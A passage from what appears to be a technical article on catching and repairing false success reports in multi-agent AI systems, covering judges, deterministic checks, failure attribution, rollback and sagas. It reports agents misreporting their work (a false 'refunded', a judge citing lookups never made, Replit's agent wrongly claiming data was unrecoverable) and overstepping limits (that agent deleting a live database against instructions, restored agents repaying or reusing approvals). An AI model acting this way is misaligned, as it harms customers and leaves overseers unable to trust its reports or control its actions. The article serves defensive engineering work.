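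If a reviewer had time to check a tenth of all runs, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, and half of the selected runs would be false alarms. Advani gives 13% for the best judge and concludes that the classifier finds several times as many. But the two figures come from different mixtures of runs. The classifier's figure fits a collection with about 7% false successes, and the judge's fits one with nearly half. If the judge's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same in the 7% collection, it would find about 16% of the false successes, and only about one in nine of its flags would be right. The classifier would still be clearly better, and it takes about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge.

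The AppWorld results are harder to interpret. The classifier scored 0.95 there and the best judge 0.54, but the judges' test set contained only failed runs, half with the status "success" and half with "fail". Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed the task. The right answer was "no" every time, so a perfect judge would have scored no better than chance. The classifier seems to have learned to separate the same two groups, and so to predict which failures the agent would admit, which an orchestrator can read in the status field.

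The classifier learns patterns specific to one setting, and its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Retraining with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought the score back to about 0.8. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the environment directly where mistakes would have serious consequences.

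Kaynar and colleagues saw the same problem with judges when an early version of their monitor asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. When they instead gave two models the correct answer and asked them to compare, the models agreed in 94% of cases. Language models are fairly good at comparing a claim with the correct answer, but they need to be given that answer.

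### Who checks the checker?

A judge's verdict is also a self-report. When a judge writes "I checked the payment service and the refund is there", the orchestrator still has only an agent's account of its own actions. The judge may never have made the lookup, like the agent that vouched for the gyms, or may have misread the result. Adding a third agent to check the judge creates the same problem with the third agent's report. If the agents run the same model, they may also make the same mistake.

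A deterministic check ends this regress because no model reports its result. The harness runs the lookup, compares two values and writes the outcome to the log, and the orchestrator's software reads that outcome directly. The check can still be wrong, as in Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, where the code that recalculated totals misread some tasks and flagged correct answers as wrong. But a program makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so an engineer can reproduce it, fix it and test the fix on past runs. Engineers can't do that reliably when an LLM judge misreads a log once.

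The regress ends with the assumptions that the harness works, its key is secret, and the check tests for the right thing. Software engineers routinely make such assumptions and know how to test them. These assumptions are much easier to defend than the assumption that an agent remembers correctly.

Some questions, such as whether a refund was fair under the shop's policy, have no deterministic check. For these, the harness can require the judge to quote the log entries behind its verdict, with their identifiers, and compare the quotations with the log. Hu and colleagues' receipts work in much the same way. The comparison catches citations of lookups that never happened, but the judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one.

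## How can a team find and repair the damage after acting on a false report?

Suppose the customer complains that her 40 dollars never arrived, and the shop finds no transfer in the payment service. The shop has to find out where the error began, so that the same thing doesn't happen to the next customer. It also has to repair what its agents did because of the false report of payment, when they sent an email, closed an order and stored several notes.

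### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Researchers call the first job failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for it. The benchmark contains 184 logs of teams that failed to answer difficult questions. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, produced 58 of them, and teams that an algorithm assembled for each question produced the other 126. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced came from Who&When.

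Each log is labeled with the agent and step responsible for the "decisive error". A mistake is decisive if the team would have succeeded had that single action been correct, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps free to adjust. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts. In the refund example, the refund agent's false "refunded" is decisive, because a truthful "the payment failed" would have let the orchestrator try again. The mail agent's email is not decisive, because a better email would not have paid the customer.

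Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. They did not rerun any team with the correction, so the labels are the experts' judgments of what would have happened.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agent and step. Their best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the longest Magentic-One logs, of roughly 90 steps or more, every method was close to zero. Those figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and later methods do better at finding the step:

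| Method | Right step, Magentic-One | Right step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, reading the log step by step | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the log step by step | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| ReCast | 33.3% | 45.4% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method for finding the step that caused a run to fail. EMFA traces back from the visible failure through the steps that supplied information to it, marking where an error entered and which agents passed it on or corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges which of them, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

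ReCast, by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), feeds the log through a language model and trains a small network on the model's internal states to rank the steps. In their GPT-5.6 Luna test, included in the table, a stronger model helped but didn't solve the problem.

ReCast found the right step in 91.4% of cases on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that the benchmark's 12,326 labels were made by software that replayed the beginning of a run exactly and then inserted one error, so the right answer is known. Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, but the gap also has other causes. ReCast had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and a random guess there is right 26% of the time, compared with about 6% for the Magentic-One runs in the same study.

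The same paper criticises explanations that rest only on reading a finished log. It argues that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the agent to that point and continue the run with only that part of the history changed. For the refund, an engineer would restore the orchestrator to the moment before it read "refunded", substitute "outcome unknown", and watch whether it queries the payment service. This gives much better evidence than a reader's opinion, but it takes more work, because the engineer has to restore the environment along with the agent and repeat the run several times to average out the model's randomness.

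### Blame for an answer that no agent wrote

The Magentic-One labels have another problem. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 runs a content filter had stopped the team and a script had then printed the final answer. The labels attribute each of these failures to an agent, most often the web surfer.

Some of that blame may be fair, since the web surfer could have made a serious mistake before the crash. But an error is decisive only if correcting it would have led to success, and nobody can tell from the log whether that is true here. The crash might have ended the run anyway, or the correction might have prevented the crash by keeping the offending text out of the orchestrator's request.

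The crashes affect the scores too. EMFA named the labelled agent in 43 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (74.1%). Only 33 of the 58 ended without a scripted answer, so at least ten of EMFA's matches were on runs that ended with one. Wang and colleagues warn that a method could score well by learning to blame the web surfer for the provider's error. They recommend that benchmarks mark such runs and report them separately. None of the 126 runs by assembled teams ended in this kind of crash.

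Faults outside the agents are generally hard to recognise. Zhang, Li and colleagues delayed requests between agents in five applications and also injected nine other kinds of fault, such as failed tools, corrupted tool output and misdirected requests. They removed the labels from the records of 250 faulty runs and gave the records to language models. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right kind of fault in 24.8% of cases, and no model got both the kind and the location right in more than 22%. Having a fault-free record of the same task helped the models recognise some kinds of fault, but not a safety check that had wrongly let a request through.

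The shop has an easier problem than the one these methods address, because it already knows that one statement, "the customer has her refund", is false, and it has a harness log. Software can search for the earliest message that makes this claim and check whether a successful payment call supports it, without judging what would have happened otherwise. Attribution methods are needed when nobody knows which statement was false, or when the trouble began with a bad plan.

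### Restoring an earlier state

The oldest way to repair a computation is to save its state at intervals (checkpoints) and return to a saved state after an error (a rollback). This is simple on one machine, but in a team of agents the checkpoints have to be consistent with one another. If the shop rolls back only the refund agent, to the moment before it wrote "refunded", the orchestrator still has that message, but the refund agent's restored state has no record of sending it. The shop therefore has to roll back the orchestrator too, along with the mail agent, which acted on the orchestrator's instruction.

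Distributed-systems researchers have methods for undoing damage, such as coordinated checkpoints, which give every process a saved state consistent with the others. Those methods can restore everything inside the system, but they can't recall an email already sent to a customer. Before a system releases something it cannot take back, it has to be sure that it will never return to a state from before the release. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

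Rollback also leaves any mistake in the plan uncorrected, so the agent repeats it. This is one reason Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

### A restored agent that pays again

A rollback can also produce an agent that is wrong about its own past. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe a user who asks an agent to transfer 500 dollars to Bob:

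1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the transfer. The bank pays Bob.
3. The agent contacts another service to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint from step 1.
5. The agent has no record of the transfer, so it makes up a new reference number and sends the transfer again. The bank doesn't recognise the number and pays Bob another 500 dollars.

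Each part worked as intended. The restored agent's context was intact but out of date, so if the orchestrator had asked between steps 4 and 5 whether the agent had paid Bob, the agent would have answered no.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running a Qwen3-32B model against a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. Ten trials with one model are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, and the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where it does the most harm. But the mechanism hardly depends on the model, because any agent that invents a random reference after a restore will invent a different one from the one it used before.

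A rollback can also lead an agent to reuse a one-time permission. Suppose a manager approves one deletion of customer data and the agent uses the approval. After a rollback, the agent has the approval again and no record of having used it. The simulated service accepted the approval again in both attempts when it checked only whether the approval was genuine, but refused every time when it kept its own list of used approvals.

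The researchers also reviewed public reports about 12 agent frameworks and tools and found complaints about repeated actions or leftover side effects for all 12. Users of CrewAI reported emails that went out twice, and users of n8n, an automation tool, reported repeated charges. Google's documentation for its agent toolkit warns that rewinding a session does not undo effects elsewhere. According to the survey, none of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

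The remedy is for the harness to keep a list of outside effects separate from the checkpoints, so that a rollback doesn't erase it. The harness records each irreversible call before sending it and adds the result afterwards. After a restore, it compares the list with the checkpoint. If a call has a recorded result, the harness can tell the agent that the call already happened. Otherwise, the call may or may not have happened, and the harness has to check with the payment service.

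If the restored agent requests a payment again, the harness can return the stored reply to the first request instead of repeating the payment. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five frameworks behave after a restore, mentions a system named Crab that does this for completed actions. This approach works if the harness can match the new request to the old one.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose using a language model for the matching. It would ignore differences in reference numbers and times but flag a different amount or recipient. If the request is substantively the same, the agent gets the old result back. If it differs, the harness blocks it until the agent or its operator declares it a new course of action. They have not yet built this, and they acknowledge that the model could be wrong. For example, it might treat a second, legitimate 40-dollar refund as a repeat of the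 first. For payments, an idempotency key that the harness creates and keeps outside the checkpoint seems safer, with the language model as a fallback for tools that don't accept keys.

### Compensating for actions that cannot be undone

When an action has left the system, the team can only take another action to offset it. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes how to do this for database transactions that run for hours or days and would block everyone else if they locked all their data throughout. Each long transaction is split into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, and each of these has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees that either all the steps complete, or it stops after some step Tj and runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cj to C1.

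A compensation restores the meaning of the earlier state, which isn't the same as restoring the state itself. The refund as a saga shows the difference:

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order "refund in progress" | Remove the mark | Nothing, unless another agent read the mark in the meantime |
| Transfer 40 dollars to the customer | Charge her 40 dollars | Two entries on her statement; the charge may also fail |
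| Email her a confirmation | None, though the shop can send a correction | She has read the first email |
| Close the order | Reopen it | Any sales report that already counted it as closed |

No later step can fully undo the email, so it belongs last, after every step that could still fail. In the original order, the shop may have to write to the customer to take back a promise.

Sagas rely on a correct record of which steps took place, and a false report makes that record wrong. Suppose the refund agent reports "refunded" without having paid, and the software that runs the saga records the transfer as complete. Then the last step fails because the order database is down. The software works backwards through its list and compensates for the transfer by charging the customer 40 dollars, so she is now owed 80 dollars instead of 40. Every compensation therefore needs the same check as the original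 claim. Before the software reverses a payment, it should confirm with the payment service that the payment exists.

Undoing completed steps is often the wrong repair. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow a system to continue from a saved point and finish the remaining steps, which is clearly better when the shop discovers the false report. The shop pays the 40 dollars, and the email that promised the customer her money becomes true, though late. If the shop had emailed a customer who was not entitled to a refund, it could make the email true only by losing money, and a person would have to decide whether to honour the promise or withdraw it.

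### Withdrawing what follows from a false report

Paying the customer corrects the accounts but not the shop's records. The orchestrator's notes still list the refund as paid on Monday, although it went through the following week. A bookkeeping agent that compares the notes with the bank statement will look for a Monday payment that doesn't exist, and may conclude that the later payment is a duplicate and reverse it.

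*Sagas* leaves this problem open. While a saga is running, other transactions can read its intermediate results, and when the system compensates for a step, it makes no attempt to notify those that have already used them. Agents use one another's results constantly, so a team needs a way to find everything that rests on the false report. If every stored statement has a provenance link to its source, software can follow the links in the other direction:

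1. Mark the refund agent's message as false and attach the lookup that disproves it.
2. Find every entry that cites the message, such as the ticked task on the task list and the order's status.
3. Withdraw each of these entries unless it has other support.
4. Repeat the search from every withdrawn entry until no new ones turn up.
5. Put actions that the software can't withdraw, such as the email, on a list for compensation or for a person to deal with.
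6. Rebuild the context of every agent that read a withdrawn entry.

The support agent found a ticked task, a sent email and a closed order that all seemed to confirm the refund. If the order cites the email, and a later note on the task list cites the order, the entries appear to support one another. An entry should count as evidence only if it can be traced to a source outside these entries, in this case a record from the payment service.

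It is hard to tell which entries an instruction depended on. The harness has a record of the exact text in the orchestrator's context when it wrote the instruction, but not of which parts mattered. If the context held 60 entries, then to be safe the harness has to treat the instruction as depending on all 60. Withdrawing one entry then means withdrawing nearly everything the orchestrator did afterwards, which amounts to a rollback. The model could give a much shorter list of the entries it relied on, but that list is another self-report, and an omitted entry would leave part of the damage in place. A compromise may be to use the model's list for drafts and notes, and the harness's longer list for anything that leads to a payment or a message to a customer, where missing something is worse than rechecking too much.

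Deleting entries also doesn't remove a claim from an agent's working text. The model may have restated "refunded" several times, and a compaction may have merged it with other facts into one sentence. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, agents typically kept a wrong belief even when they changed their plan. Starting a fresh agent from only the checked entries is more reliable than telling the old agent to disregard what it has read.

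### How far current systems go

Few systems offer even a basic rollback of stored information. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and they call rollback the rarest capability. Their requirements for such agents include that a deletion reaches everything derived from the deleted item, that the origin of each item survives every change, and that someone can trace what a rollback affected. In their view, researchers have concentrated on storing and retrieving information and done much less work on correcting it. They describe their collection as an overview of the field, not a complete list.

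Dittany (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed repair system among recent work, and it repairs a run while the team is still working. Before the run, it reads the application's code and the user's request and builds a graph of the results the task needs. The graph records the conditions each result must meet and links the result to the steps that will use it. During the run, Dittany checks results against their conditions and chooses between two kinds of repair.

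In one example, Dittany repairs a plan for a family trip with a budget of 3,000 dollars. One agent returns a list of hotels and transport that is cut off partway. The agent's inputs were fine, so Dittany repeats only that action. Later, the plan combines 2,880 dollars of lodging with 720 dollars of transport and exceeds the budget by 600 dollars. Repeating the last step would not help, because none of the hotels found so far is both large enough and cheap enough. Dittany keeps the route and the transport, adds a new search for lodging under 2,280 dollars, and checks the total again.

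Sun and colleagues tested it on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications:

| Method | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% |
| Return to an earlier state and try again | 58.2% |
| Agent reviews its own work and retries (Reflexion) | 63.5% |
| Dittany | 84.8% |

Dittany used about 18% more tokens than running without repair and 13% fewer than the rollback method. Rolling back to an earlier state gained almost nothing, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' view that a restored agent tends to repeat the error. However, Dittany's designers made this comparison.

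For false reports, the gain depends on what evidence the checks examine. Dittany's checks found 79% of failures, and language models wrote many of the conditions. A condition that requires a message confirming the refund would accept a false "refunded", while one that requires the payment service's record would not. Dittany also prevents later steps from using a bad result, which takes less work than withdrawing it afterwards. Its larger repairs add missing work or revise unfinished work, so they don't cover an email that has already been sent.

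### When the agent says that nothing can be recovered

Asking an agent that has lost data what can still be saved is a poor idea, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. By his account, which he posted as events unfolded, the agent deleted the application's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

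When Lemkin asked whether the data could be restored, the agent told him that a rollback would not work in this case. He tried it anyway, and the data came back. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, pointed out that the service kept backups, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

The agent's misreport was unusual because it overstated the damage. Nobody outside the company can say why the agent made it, and the agent's own explanation would be another self-report that could also be wrong. Most likely, the agent never looked at the backups and wrote what is often true of deleted databases. If Lemkin had believed the report, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or written new data over what he could have restored.

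The opposite error would be worse, because an agent that wrongly believes a backup exists may go ahead with a deletion it would otherwise have avoided. In both cases, the team can find out what is recoverable from the list of backups and the harness's record of outside effects, without relying on the agent. The harness can read the list, restore the latest backup into a separate copy, and count the records before anyone decides what to do with the damaged original. It should also remove the agent's write access until that decision is made, because an agent that tries to repair its own mistake may act on the same false belief that caused it.
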